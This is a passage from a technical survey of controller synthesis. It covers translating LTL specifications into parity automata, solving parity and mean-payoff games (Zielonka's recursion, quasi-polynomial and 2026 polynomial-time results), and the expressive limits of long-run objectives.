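It is weaker than Pnueli's requirement G(r → F g), that every request leads to a grant. If a client makes only one request and never receives a grant, the run violates Pnueli's requirement but satisfies this one. When requests recur forever, the two are equivalent.

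### One specification from formula to game

The formula holds exactly when grants recur forever or requests eventually stop. A deterministic parity automaton with three states can check this. The next letter alone determines its next state, so it remembers only the latest step.

| Latest letter | Automaton state | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| no request, no grant | quiet | 0 |
| request, no grant | asked | 1 |
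| grant, with or without a request | granted | 2 |

If grants recur, the highest recurring priority is 2 and the automaton accepts. If grants stop but requests recur, that priority is 1 and the automaton rejects. If both stop, the highest recurring priority is 0 and the automaton accepts.

The formula needs more than two priorities. On words without grants, it reduces to "requests eventually stop", which no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise, by the argument about a and b above. On words with a request at every step, it reduces to "grants recur forever". Shifting the priorities of a deterministic co-Büchi automaton for that property would give a deterministic Büchi automaton for "grants eventually stop", which the same argument rules out. Klaus Wagner proved in 1979 that, for deterministic automata, each additional priority makes new properties recognisable.

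A small example of a system to control is a server with one client. In each round the client either sends a request or stays quiet, and the server then decides whether to issue a grant. A grant overheats the server, so it must spend the next round cooling and cannot issue a grant in that round. The model has two states, ready and cooling.

The product construction runs the automaton alongside this model. Each product state pairs an automaton state with a model state and takes its priority from the automaton state. Only three of the six possible pairs can occur, because the server is cooling exactly when the latest round contained a grant.

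| Product state | Priority | After a grant | After an unanswered request | After a quiet round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ready, quiet) | 0 | (cooling, granted) | (ready, asked) | (ready, quiet) |
| (ready, asked) | 1 | (cooling, granted) | (ready, asked) | (ready, quiet) |
| (cooling, granted) | 2 | not possible | (ready, asked) | (ready, quiet) |

(Halfway through a round, when the client has moved and the server has not, the play keeps the priority of the state in which the round began.)

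A parity game on a small graph has now replaced the temporal formula. The server wins if the highest recurring priority is even. It can win by issuing a grant in (ready, asked) and doing nothing in (ready, quiet). If the play returns to (ready, asked) infinitely often, each visit leads to (cooling, granted), so priority 2 recurs. Otherwise the play eventually stays in (ready, quiet), and the highest recurring priority is 0.

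This strategy is positional in the product because the automaton records whether the last round left a request unanswered, which the server's own state "ready" does not. To get a working controller, an engineer runs the automaton next to the real server and looks up the action for the current pair of server and automaton states. This gives a finite-memory strategy for the original model. If the client's requests come at random with fixed probabilities, the same product is an MDP with the same priorities. For MDPs, automata that stop guessing after finitely many steps (limit-deterministic automata) can also be enough.

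### The cost of the automaton

Three states were enough in this example because the formula depends on little of the past. The general translation takes two steps, and each can increase the number of states exponentially.

The first step produces a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. Each state stores a set of subformulas that the rest of the word must satisfy, so a formula of length n leads to 2^O(n) states. The second step makes the automaton deterministic. In 1988, Shmuel Safra showed how to convert a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with m states into a deterministic Rabin automaton with 2^O(m log m) states, and Max Michel proved that this growth is unavoidable in general. Nir Piterman later adapted Safra's construction to produce a parity automaton directly. If we ignore the constants in these bounds, a formula of length 10 may need 1,024 states after the first step and 2^10,240 after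 the second, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time. The automata-based method stays within that bound, so it is essentially optimal in the worst case. Checking whether an existing system satisfies an LTL formula takes only polynomial memory. Ohlmann cautions against reading too much into this contrast, since a verification tool receives the model as input, and the model is generally already exponential in size.

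Most of the growth comes from building the automaton. The size of the game depends on both the automaton and the model, but the number of priorities is only singly exponential in the length of the formula. With so few priorities relative to the number of states, modern algorithms solve parity games in polynomial time. Automata for S1S, the original logic, can be far larger. Every negation can add another exponential, so no fixed tower of exponentials bounds their size.

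Pnueli said in the 2006 talk that the doubly exponential result "discouraged further research on the subject for a long time". To avoid that complexity, he promoted GR(1), a restricted class of specifications that Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced that year. Apart from conditions on single steps, a GR(1) specification requires each of several guarantees to hold infinitely often if each of several assumptions about the environment does. The formula GF r → GF g is the simplest case. With more assumptions and guarantees, one counter cycles through the assumptions and another through the guarantees. The automaton issues priority 2 when the guarantee counter completes a round, 1 when only the assumption counter does, and 0 otherwise. The game still has three priorities, but the counters multiply the number of states by roughly the number of assumptions times the number of guarantees.

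Often a specification can be implemented only if it includes assumptions about the environment. In one of Pnueli's examples, an arbiter serves two clients and cannot withdraw a grant until the client releases the resource. If the first client keeps the resource forever, the arbiter can never serve the second. Once the specification assumes that clients eventually release the resource, a client can no longer make the arbiter violate the specification in this way. Engineers used GR(1) to synthesise an arbiter for AMBA AHB, an industrial standard for communication between the components of a chip.

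Translation from full LTL has also improved. Thomas Henzinger and Piterman observed in 2006 that a game can use a nondeterministic automaton if some rule can resolve every choice from the letters read so far and still find an accepting sequence whenever the word has one. These automata are now called history-deterministic, and they can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones. Prakash proved, partly in joint work with Karoliina Lehtinen, that an algorithm can recognise them in polynomial time if the number of priorities is fixed. The synthesis tool Strix translates parts of an LTL formula into separate parity automata, combines them and solves the resulting game. It won the main competition for such tools every year from 2018 to at least 2021. Evidently, many of the formulas that engineers write are easier to handle than the worst case.

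A large automaton is also a problem after the game is solved, because its states become the controller's memory. The lecture notes *Reactive Synthesis* point out that the classical method is asymptotically optimal in the size of the specification but can produce controllers that are larger than necessary. Bounded synthesis avoids this by searching directly for a controller within a size limit and raising the limit until it finds one.

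## Solving parity and mean-payoff games, 1979 to 2026

Combining a model with a specification automaton produces a game on a finite graph. Solving a parity game means finding the states from which the controller can win, and a strategy that wins from them. Solving a mean-payoff game means finding the value of each state, which is the highest average reward the controller can guarantee from there, along with optimal strategies. Results from the autumn of 2026 showed that both problems have polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. Both questions had been open for decades.

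### Positional strategies as proofs

Liggett and Lippman's theorem of 1969 implied that both players of a mean-payoff game have optimal positional strategies. In 1979 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a direct proof for games without chance, using a finite version of the game. The finite game stops when the token first revisits a state, and the score is the average reward on the cycle this closes. On a graph with n states this takes at most n moves, so working backwards gives a value and optimal strategies for both players.

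The controller can reuse its finite strategy in the infinite game. Whenever the play closes a cycle, the controller deletes that cycle from its record of the history and chooses its next moves from what remains. Every deleted cycle has an average of at least v. The remaining record never has more than n − 1 moves, too few to affect the long-run average, so the controller guarantees at least v. By the same argument, the environment can keep the average at or below v, so v is also the value of the infinite game.

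This strategy still needs the record. To see why the controller can do without it, suppose that one of its states has two outgoing edges. If it sometimes takes one edge and sometimes the other, the play splits into two interleaved parts, and the average of the whole lies between the averages of the parts. The environment can answer each part with its best strategy for the game in which only that edge exists. Alternating therefore never beats sticking to the better edge, and the controller can discard the other. Repeating this at every state leaves a positional strategy. (The argument fails when the controller must satisfy a parity objective as well, because alternating can then be better than either edge alone.)

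Positional strategies make answers easy to check. If the value of a state is at least θ, the controller's optimal positional strategy is a short proof. With that strategy fixed, only the environment has choices left, and the best it can do is steer the play to the reachable cycle with the lowest average reward. Richard Karp published a fast algorithm for finding such cycles in 1978. If the value is below θ, the environment's optimal positional strategy proves it in the same way. Deciding whether the value is at least θ is therefore in both NP and co-NP, the classes of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers, respectively, have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding who wins a parity game is also in both classes, and there the check looks for cycles whose highest priority is odd or even. Marcin Jurdziński showed in 1998 that the form of proof can be chosen so that every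 true answer has exactly one.

If any of the hardest problems in NP were also in co-NP, the two classes would be equal, which most researchers think unlikely. Membership in both classes is therefore evidence that these games are not among the hardest problems in NP, but it does not provide a fast algorithm. A controller with 100 states and two choices in each has 2¹⁰⁰ positional strategies, too many to try.

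Dorfman and Zwick proved that finding optimal strategies from a complete list of the values is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as solving a mean-payoff game from scratch. The same is true of finding one player's optimal strategy from the other's. A best response to the known strategy is easy to compute, but it may not be optimal. Suppose that at u the controller can stay and receive 0 forever, or move to v with a payoff of 0. At v the environment can stay, which gives the controller 0 forever, or return to u, which gives the controller −2. Staying at v is optimal for the environment, since the controller can always secure 0 by staying at u. Against that strategy, moving to v is a best response, with an average of 0. But if the environment always returned to u instead, moving to v each time would give the controller an average of −1.

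### Zielonka's recursion

Wiesław Zielonka published a simple algorithm for parity games in 1998, building on earlier work by McNaughton. Its main tool is the attractor, the set of states from which a player can force the token into a target set. To compute a player's attractor, the algorithm starts with the target set and adds any state where that player moves and at least one edge leads into the set, or where the opponent moves and every edge leads into the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to add.

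The recursion then works as follows:

1. Let d be the highest priority in the game. Call the player who benefits if d recurs P, and the opponent Q. P is the controller if d is even and the environment if d is odd.
2. Compute P's attractor A to the states with priority d. Remove A and solve the smaller game that remains.
3. If P wins from every state of the smaller game, P wins from every state of the original one.
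4. Otherwise Q wins the smaller game from some set W. Compute Q's attractor B to W in the original game. Q wins from all of B. Remove B, solve what remains, and keep that answer for the remaining states.

In step 3, if a play keeps returning to A, P can force priority d each time, so d occurs infinitely often. If the play eventually stays outside A, P wins with its strategy for the smaller game. In step 4, P cannot move from W into A, because any state where P had such an edge would already belong to A. Q can therefore use its winning strategy for the smaller game in the original one.

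Here is a game with four states:

| State | Who moves | Priority | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | environment | 4 | b, c |
| b | controller | 1 | a, d |
| c | environment | 3 | c |
| d | environment | 2 | b, d |

The highest priority is 4, at a, so P is the controller. The controller can move from b to a, so b joins the attractor. Neither c nor d joins, because the token cannot leave c and the environment can stay at d. Removing a and b leaves c and d, each with only a self-loop. The environment wins from c, where 3 recurs, and the controller wins from d, where 2 recurs.

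Since the environment wins from c, the algorithm goes to step 4. The environment can move from a to c, so a joins its attractor. The controller can move from b to d, and d has no edge into the attractor, so b and d both stay out. In the remaining game, the only edge from b leads to d. Every play there visits d infinitely often, so the controller wins from both states.

The controller therefore wins from b and d, and the environment wins from a and c. The controller would lose by moving from b to a, even though a has the highest even priority, because the environment would then move to c, which the token could never leave.

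All the strategies are positional because they combine attractor moves with positional strategies for smaller games. The recursion is therefore also a proof that players need no memory to win parity games on finite graphs. But each call can make two more, and Oliver Friedmann showed in 2011 that the running time can be exponential. Such cases are rare among the games that engineers generate, and the algorithm is still a standard choice in practice.

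### From priorities to rewards

Anuj Puri in 1995 and Jurdziński in 1998 showed how to turn any parity game into a mean-payoff game on the same graph by giving each state with priority p the reward (−n)ᵖ, where n is the number of states. Even priorities give positive rewards and odd ones negative, and each step up in priority multiplies the reward's magnitude by n.

Suppose both players use positional strategies. The play then ends in a cycle that visits each of its states once per round. If the highest priority p on the cycle is even and above 0, some state earns nᵖ. At most n − 1 other states share the cycle, and each of them loses at most nᵖ⁻¹. The total for one round is at least

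nᵖ − (n − 1)nᵖ⁻¹ = nᵖ⁻¹,

which is positive. With three states, one reward of 9 for priority 2 outweighs two rewards of −3 for priority 1, leaving 3. If p is 0, every reward on the cycle is 1. If p is odd, the same calculation with the signs reversed gives a negative total. Both players have optimal positional strategies in both games, so the controller wins the parity game from a state exactly when the mean-payoff value there is positive.

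In the four-state example, a, b, c and d receive weights 256, −4, −64 and 16. From b the controller moves to d. The environment then sends the token straight back, for an average of (−4 + 16)/2 = 6, which is lower than the average of 16 from staying at d. The value is 6 from b and d, and −64 from a and c, so the signs match Zielonka's answer.

The reduction preserves who wins the game, but some runs satisfy the parity objective and fail the mean-payoff objective. In a three-state game, a run that alternates between 99 steps at priority 1 and one step at priority 2 satisfies the parity objective, but its average reward is (9 − 297)/100 = −2.88. This does not matter for solving the game, because a controller that can make priority 2 recur in a three-state graph can also make it appear at least once every three steps.

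The rewards can be very large. With 100 states and priorities up to 10, they reach 10²⁰.

### Adding chance

If there is chance but no opponent, as in an MDP, the optimal values for both objectives can be computed in polynomial time. A linear program computes the best mean payoff. For parity, an algorithm finds the end components whose highest priority is even, then computes the best probability of reaching one of them. An end component is a set of states where the agent can stay forever and keep visiting every state in the set.

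Positional strategies remain optimal for either objective when the game has both chance and an opponent. Fixing one player's strategy leaves the other with an MDP, so the decision problems are still in NP and co-NP. But with the rewards (−n)ᵖ, the mean payoff can now have the wrong sign. Suppose there are two states, one with priority 1 and one with priority 2. The token moves from the first to the second with probability 1/10 at each step, and always returns from the second to the first. Priority 2 recurs with probability 1, so the parity objective is met, but each reward of 4 comes with an average of ten rewards of −2, so the mean payoff is negative.

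A larger base corrects the sign. If all probabilities are fractions with denominator D, then among the states that recur together, none is more than Dⁿ⁻¹ times as frequent as another. A base of nDⁿ⁻¹ is therefore large enough, and it reduces to n when D is 1. In the example the base is 20, so each reward of 400 comes with ten rewards of −20 on average. The numbers are huge, but they have only polynomially many digits.

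This is only part of a reduction, because chance can lead the play into different parts of the graph, and solving a stochastic parity game requires finding the probability of winning. Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger published a full polynomial-time reduction from stochastic parity games to stochastic mean-payoff games in 2008.

In 2009 Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen proved a broader equivalence between simple stochastic games and stochastic parity, mean-payoff and discounted games. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these would give one for all the others. In a simple stochastic game, which Anne Condon had studied in 1992, the controller tries to reach a target while an opponent and coin tosses interfere. This becomes a mean-payoff game if the token stays at the target once it arrives, earning reward 1 per step, and every other reward is 0. The average is then 1 if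 the play reaches the target and 0 if it does not. The equivalence means that parity and mean payoff are equally hard once chance is present. Without chance, researchers had a reduction only from parity to mean payoff.

### Pseudo-polynomial and quasi-polynomial time

Zwick and Paterson's 1996 algorithm for mean-payoff games without chance solves the game for a finite number of steps. Let vₖ(s) be the largest total reward that the controller can guarantee in k steps from s. Then

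vₖ₊₁(s) = r(s) + max or min of vₖ(s′),

with the maximum over next states s′ if the controller moves at s and the minimum if the environment does. If rewards are whole numbers of size at most W, vₖ(s) differs from k times the true value by at most 2nW. The true value is the average of at most n whole numbers, and two different averages of this kind are more than 1/n² apart. After 4n³W rounds, vₖ(s)/k is within 1/(2n²) of the true value, so only one candidate fits.

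For 100 states and rewards up to 10, the algorithm takes 40 million rounds, which is feasible. For the parity game with rewards up to 10²⁰, it takes 4 × 10²⁶. Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the reward bound W but exponential in the number of digits of W. Expressing the rewards in cents instead of dollars can therefore multiply the work by 100.

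Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain and three colleagues found a far better algorithm for parity games in 2017. *Favorite Theorems* (2024), a series on the blog *Computational Complexity*, included it among its choices for the decade. The algorithm searches a play for evidence of a cycle whose highest priority is even. This evidence is a chain of moments in the play where the highest priority between each moment and the next is even. In a game with n states, a chain of more than n moments must include the same state twice, and the play between those two moments is such a cycle. An environment with a positional winning strategy never allows one.

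Storing whole chains would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a summary with about log₂ n entries. Entry i records whether a chain of 2ⁱ moments exists and, if so, the highest priority since it ended. Short chains merge into longer ones, much as digits carry in binary addition. With 100 states and priorities from 1 to 10, the summary needs seven entries with eleven possible values each, so there are at most 11⁷ summaries, about 19 million. The controller only has to force a chain of 128 moments, and an attractor computation on pairs of states and summaries determines whether it can.

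In general, the running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning n to a power that grows like the logarithm of the number of priorities. In 2019, Paweł Parys modified Zielonka's recursion to run in quasi-polynomial time as well.

In 2020, Nathanaël Fijalkow, Paweł Gawrychowski and Pierre Ohlmann studied the structure shared by the new parity algorithms and found that it does not give a quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games. For games that combine both objectives, *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for solving mean-payoff parity games* (Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić, 2018) gives an algorithm whose running time is quasi-polynomial in the parity part but pseudo-polynomial in the rewards.

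Recent results suggest that hard mean-payoff games are unusual because their rewards must be finely tuned. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives algorithms that run in polynomial time on average once small random noise is added to the rewards. Bruno Loff and Mateusz Skomra had proved this in 2024 for a restricted class of graphs, and they independently extended it to all graphs.

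Worst-case bounds improved in October 2026, when OpenAI released a large set of mathematical papers written by an unreleased AI model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games as one of forty groups of results in theoretical computer science. The group covers mean-payoff games with and without chance, and mean-payoff parity games. According to Lu and colleagues, the algorithm for stochastic mean-payoff games finds the states with a value of at least 0, and its running time on an input of L bits is 2 to a power of order (log L)². If we ignore constants, an input of 1,000 bits takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for an exponential algorithm.

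### Searching for a fixed point

In the same month, Soleymani and Farina's *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) reached quasi-polynomial time for stochastic games by another route, using the discounted version of the problem. If x is a list of guesses for the values of all states, f(x) is the list of values that the players would get if they played one step optimally and then collected the amounts in x. Only the true values satisfy f(x) = x, so they are the fixed point of f. Applying f multiplies the largest error in the list by at most the discount factor γ.

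Applying f repeatedly therefore leads to the answer, but at γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ each additional correct decimal digit can take about 23 billion applications.

A faster method has to get more information from each evaluation of f. When f is applied to a guess x, the entry furthest from its true value moves in the right direction, but the other entries may move in the wrong one. For example, if the true values are (0, 0), γ is 0.9 and the guess is (10, 1), then f(x) could be (9, 5), which improves the first entry and worsens the second. An algorithm that does not know the true values cannot tell which entry moved in the right direction.

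Soleymani and Farina's algorithm keeps a cube that contains the true values and shortens each side by one eighth in every round, so about 520 rounds shrink a cube of side 1 to side 10⁻³⁰. For each entry, the algorithm must determine which of two opposite faces it can safely move inwards. It first solves two problems with half as many entries, which gives directions that are reliable only when the true value lies extremely close to a face. It then repeats this with varied cubes and takes a weighted majority vote, a technique from machine learning called boosting. The repeated splitting into smaller problems makes the running time quasi-polynomial. Soleymani and Farina pointed out that if these fixed points could be found in polynomial time, simple stochastic games could be solved in polynomial time too, and so could stochastic parity and mean-payoff games.

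The missing method came from work on linear programming. As Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains, researchers had long been able to solve linear programs in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic operations grew with the number of digits in the data. A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this: the number of operations depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. OpenAI's paper "Strongly polynomial linear programming", released on 24 November 2026, gave the first such algorithm for linear programs in general. (Since average reward in an MDP is a linear program, the result applies to MDPs directly.)

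Lu and colleagues adapted a search procedure from that paper. It keeps a large pool of hypotheses, each a guess at where the solution lies in a few entries. The procedure chooses each trial point as a compromise between the hypotheses, weighted by their past success, and then gives more weight to those consistent with the directions in which f moves the entries. A hypothesis that is right about the trustworthy entries gains weight over time, so the procedure doesn't need to identify those entries in advance.

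Lu and colleagues used this procedure to prove a lemma for every function f that never increases the largest difference between corresponding entries of two lists. The search finds a list x that differs from f(x) by at most 2⁻ᵠ in every entry, in time polynomial in q and the number of entries. This is the polynomial-time method that Soleymani and Farina had asked for. Combined with known reductions, it gives polynomial-time algorithms for stochastic parity, mean-payoff and discounted games, however many random states they contain. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games with perfect information among the advances of late November. The result does not automatically extend to mean-payoff parity games, because Andersson and Miltersen's equivalence does not cover them.

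### A strongly polynomial algorithm

The main theorem of Lu and colleagues is stronger for games with few random states. For any fixed number of them, the number of operations does not depend on the size of the rewards or on the transition probabilities. With no random states, this gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for deterministic mean-payoff games. Parity games reduce to these games through the rewards (−n)ᵖ, so they can also be solved in polynomial time. In October, Dorfman and Zwick still called the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games "a major open problem". Their four equivalent problems can now all be solved in polynomial time.

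The algorithm for deterministic games picks a discount factor close enough to 1 and keeps one positional strategy for each player. It computes what each strategy guarantees against the best response. The controller's guarantee is a lower bound on the value of each state, and the environment's is an upper bound. If the bounds are equal at every state, both strategies are optimal.

If the bounds disagree, let G be the largest gap between them. The algorithm takes the midpoints of the bounds and searches for a fixed point of a modified f whose entries stay within G/4 of those midpoints. It then uses the best edges at that fixed point to choose which actions to change. After the changes, the largest gap is at most G/2.

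A gap could be halved forever, so the proof must show that it soon reaches exactly zero. Every possible gap is a combination, with small whole-number coefficients, of a fixed list of rewards multiplied by simple functions of γ, so the size of a nonzero gap must fall within certain ranges. For example, if every reward were a small multiple of either 1 or 10¹⁰⁰, the gaps would be roughly of size 1 or roughly of size 10¹⁰⁰, and a gap that fell out of the upper range would immediately land in the lower one. In general there are polynomially many ranges, and repeated halving crosses each in polynomially many rounds. A gap below the lowest range must be zero.

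The algorithm handles a random state by replacing it with a final state of unknown value x and running the solver for the simpler game with x as a symbol. Whenever the solver has to compare two quantities that involve x, the result depends on whether the true x lies above or below some number y. The algorithm determines this by solving the simpler game again with x = y and checking whether y is too high or too low for the original random state. Each random state thus places one solver inside another and roughly squares the running time. With k random states and a graph of size N, the number of operations is N to a power of order 2ᵏ. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent is about a thousand times as large for ten random states as for none.

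Even without random states, the procedure is far too slow to use. With the constants in the proof, searching for a fixed point with ten entries takes more than 10⁸⁵ trial evaluations. A ten-state game with two choices per state has only 1,024 pairs of positional strategies, so trying them all would be much faster. The theorem shows that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and later work may lower the exponents. For now, engineers have good reason to keep using Zielonka's recursion and similar methods.

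### The size of the game

All these bounds measure running time against the size of the graph, which is often the main obstacle. A plant with 50 components, each either on or off, has 2⁵⁰ states, about 10¹⁵. Even looking at each state once would be difficult. If the input is a short description of the components, deciding whether the controller can force a visit to a target state is complete for exponential time. The problem therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, regardless of how open questions such as P versus NP are resolved.

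The specification adds to the size of the game graph, so solving the final game faster cannot remove the doubly exponential complexity of LTL synthesis. The 2017 algorithms already solved the parity games that LTL formulas produce in time polynomial in the size of the graph. The November results matter more for mean-payoff games, where the bounds for earlier algorithms depended on the size of the rewards.

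## What long-run objectives can and cannot express, 1985 to 2023

Solving a game is useful only if its objective captures what the designer wants. Parity and mean-payoff objectives ignore any finite prefix of a run, but many requirements concern single moments, such as the requirement that a robot never cross a ledge. Other requirements concern the long run but need more memory than a finite automaton has, or finer distinctions than an average can make.

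### Safety and liveness

In 1977 Leslie Lamport divided the requirements on programs into safety, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the division precise in 1985. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) explains it with an imaginary monitor that observes a run one step at a time and can check every possible continuation. A property is a safety property, like "never enter B", if the monitor can detect every violation after finitely many steps. It is a liveness property, like "visit B at least once", if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it, so the monitor can never rule out that the run will satisfy the property.

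Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. "Wait in A until a signal arrives, which must happen eventually" combines a safety property (do not leave A before the signal) with a liveness property (the signal arrives). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S contain the runs whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. S is a safety property because any run outside S has a finite beginning that rules P out. Let L contain the runs that are in P or outside S. A run belongs to both S and L exactly when it belongs to P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. Either some continuation is in P, or all its continuations are outside S.

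Separating safety from liveness is useful because they need different proofs. To prove safety, an engineer looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving liveness usually takes a ranking function, which measures the distance to the desired event and cannot decrease forever.

### Putting the past into the automaton

If every sequence of priorities is allowed, any parity objective with both even and odd priorities is a liveness property, and so is its complement. This is because any finite sequence can continue with 2, 2, 2, … or with 1, 1, 1, …, and one continuation satisfies the objective while the other violates it. The same is true of mean payoff with a threshold between the lowest and highest rewards. Neither objective can express safety through the labels alone, but both can with the product construction, because the automaton can record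 that an event has occurred.

For "never enter B", the automaton has a state *ok* with priority 0 and a state *violated* with priority 1. When the robot enters B, the automaton moves permanently to *violated*, so the run fails. For "visit B at least once", the automaton starts in *waiting*, with priority 1, and moves permanently to *done*, with priority 2, when the robot enters B.

An automaton can track deadlines in the same way. If the server must grant every request within three steps, the automaton counts the steps since the oldest unanswered request and moves to *violated* when the count passes three. A deadline of k steps takes roughly k states. With steps of one millisecond, a deadline of 50 milliseconds needs about 50 states, but a deadline of one day needs more than 86 million.

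Mean payoff can use the same automata, with reward 1 in *ok* and *done*, reward 0 in *violated* and *waiting*, and a threshold of 1. The rewards eventually stop changing for each of these properties, so the average equals the final reward.

### What parity cannot express

A parity automaton can enforce any fixed deadline, but it cannot require only that the gaps between visits to B stay below some unspecified bound. If it could, some parity automaton would accept exactly the runs that visit B infinitely often with unbounded gaps, because omega-regular properties are closed under complement and intersection. Such runs exist, for example with gaps of 1, 2, 3, … steps. But any parity automaton that accepts a run also accepts one that eventually repeats a fixed cycle. That cycle can be any stretch of the accepted run that starts and ends in the same state and contains the highest recurring priority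 but nothing higher. If the cycle visits B, the gaps are bounded, and if it does not, the visits stop. Either way, the automaton should have rejected the repeating run.

Parity automata also cannot express proportions. Suppose a parity automaton with n states accepts exactly the words over the letters a and b in which the long-run proportion of b's, taken as a liminf, is at least half. It must accept the word that alternates between n a's and n b's. While reading a block of n a's, it passes through n + 1 states, counting the one where it starts, so it visits some state twice. Inserting a second copy of the a's read between those two visits, in every block of a's, gives a new word. On this word the automaton repeats the states between the two visits and then continues as before, so the set of recurring states does not change and it accepts the word. But every block of a's now has at least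 one extra a, so b's make up at most n/(2n + 1) of the letters, which is less than half.

Some mean-payoff thresholds define omega-regular conditions. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger proved this in *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (2010) for any isolated threshold when a deterministic automaton assigns the rewards. A threshold is isolated if no run's mean payoff falls within some fixed distance of it. Every run eventually stays in a part of the automaton where each state can reach every other. The possible averages in such a part fill the interval from its lowest cycle average to its highest. An isolated threshold lies outside all these intervals, so whether a run meets it depends only on the part where the run ends up, which a Büchi automaton can check.

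In the earlier choice between Take and Wait, the only possible averages are 1 and 2, so a threshold of 1.5 is isolated and means "choose Wait". The robot can achieve every average from 0 to 1, so no threshold in that range is isolated. If a threshold is isolated, a small enough change in the rewards does not change which runs pass. For other thresholds, an arbitrarily small measurement error in the rewards can change which runs pass.

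### What mean payoff cannot express

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 only when it visits B, and it visits B at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By step n it has made about √n visits, so its average reward per step is about 1/√n, which tends to 0. A robot that never visits B also has a mean payoff of 0. Both robots fail any threshold above 0 and meet a threshold of 0, although only the first keeps returning to B.

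Even with a more elaborate reward scheme, mean payoff cannot express some long-run objectives. In *Quantitative Languages*, first published in 2008, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger studied automata that put a weight on each transition and give every infinite word a score. When the score is the mean payoff, these are called limit-average automata. They can specify a motor's average energy use, for example, with a weight of 2 for each step the motor is on, 0 for each step it is off and 10 each time it switches on or off. But they cannot separate words with infinitely many a's from those with only finitely many.

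Suppose that, for some threshold θ, a word scores at least θ exactly when it has infinitely many a's. Every cycle on which the automaton reads only b's must then average less than θ, since otherwise a word that ends in bbb… could score at least θ. There are finitely many such cycles without repeated states, so all of them average at most some α below θ. Take a word with infinitely many a's, separated by ever-longer runs of b's. The automaton spends almost all its time on cycles of b's, so the word scores at most α, which contradicts the assumption.

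By a similar argument, a deterministic limit-average automaton also cannot recognise "only finitely many a's". A nondeterministic one can recognise it by guessing when the last a has passed and giving every later b a weight of 1. As with Büchi automata, this guess does not help in a game.

These results are compatible with the reduction from parity games to mean-payoff games, which preserves the winner of the game even though a single run can satisfy one objective and fail the other. Ever-growing gaps require infinite memory, and they never arise when both players use positional strategies, because the play then eventually repeats a short cycle forever.

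### Levels of logical complexity

The Borel hierarchy ranks sets of runs by how many alternations between "for every" and "there is" their definitions need. Reachability ("there is a step at which the robot is in B") and safety ("at every step, the robot is outside B") are on the first level. Büchi objectives ("for every step, there is a later step at which the robot is in B") and co-Büchi objectives ("there is a step after which the robot is always outside B") are on the second.

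A parity objective depends only on which priorities recur, so it is a finite combination of second-level conditions. *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) therefore places omega-regular objectives in the first two and a half levels. "The mean payoff is at least θ" has one more alternation: for every m there is a step after which the running average is always at least θ − 1/m. Chatterjee and colleagues note that these threshold objectives are complete for the third level, so in general they have no simpler definition. Their completeness is another proof that some of them are not omega-regular.

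Small changes in the wording can change the level. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games*, compare the four standard versions, here with a threshold of 0:

| Requirement | Definition in terms of the running average | Level |
|---|---|---|
| liminf > 0 | For some m and i, it is at least 1/m at every step after i | second |
| limsup ≥ 0 | For all m and i, it is at least −1/m at some step after i | second |
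| liminf ≥ 0 | For every m there is an i such that it is at least −1/m at every step after i | third |
| limsup > 0 | For some m and every i, it is at least 1/m at some step after i | third |

On finite graphs, positional strategies are enough for all four versions. On infinite graphs, the controller still needs no memory for liminf > 0, but finite memory is not enough for limsup ≥ 0. In one example by Bose and colleagues, the environment repeatedly chooses a loss of any size, and the controller must answer with a gain at least as large. If every state has finitely many moves, a controller that knows the current state and the number of steps so far can win whenever winning is possible. In the example, the environment needs many steps to set up a large loss, so the step count is an upper bound on the loss.

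Objectives at higher levels of the Borel hierarchy do not always require more memory. *A positional $\Pi^0_3$-complete objective* (Casares, Ohlmann and Vandenhove, 2024) presents a third-level objective for which the controller needs no memory on graphs of any size.

An objective on a higher level also cannot always express everything below it. Mean payoff is on the third level but cannot express a Büchi objective. A reward scheme with unlimited memory could, by giving a reward of 1 − 1/k on every step after the kth visit to B until the next visit. The average reward then tends to 1 if the visits recur forever, and to 1 − 1/k if they stop after k visits. A threshold of 1 therefore accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the Büchi objective, but no finite automaton can store k.

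The condition "the gaps stay below some bound" is only on the second level of the Borel hierarchy, since it requires a single bound k to hold at every step. Parity objectives can be logically more complex than this, but they cannot express it because finite automata lack the memory.

### Several rewards at once

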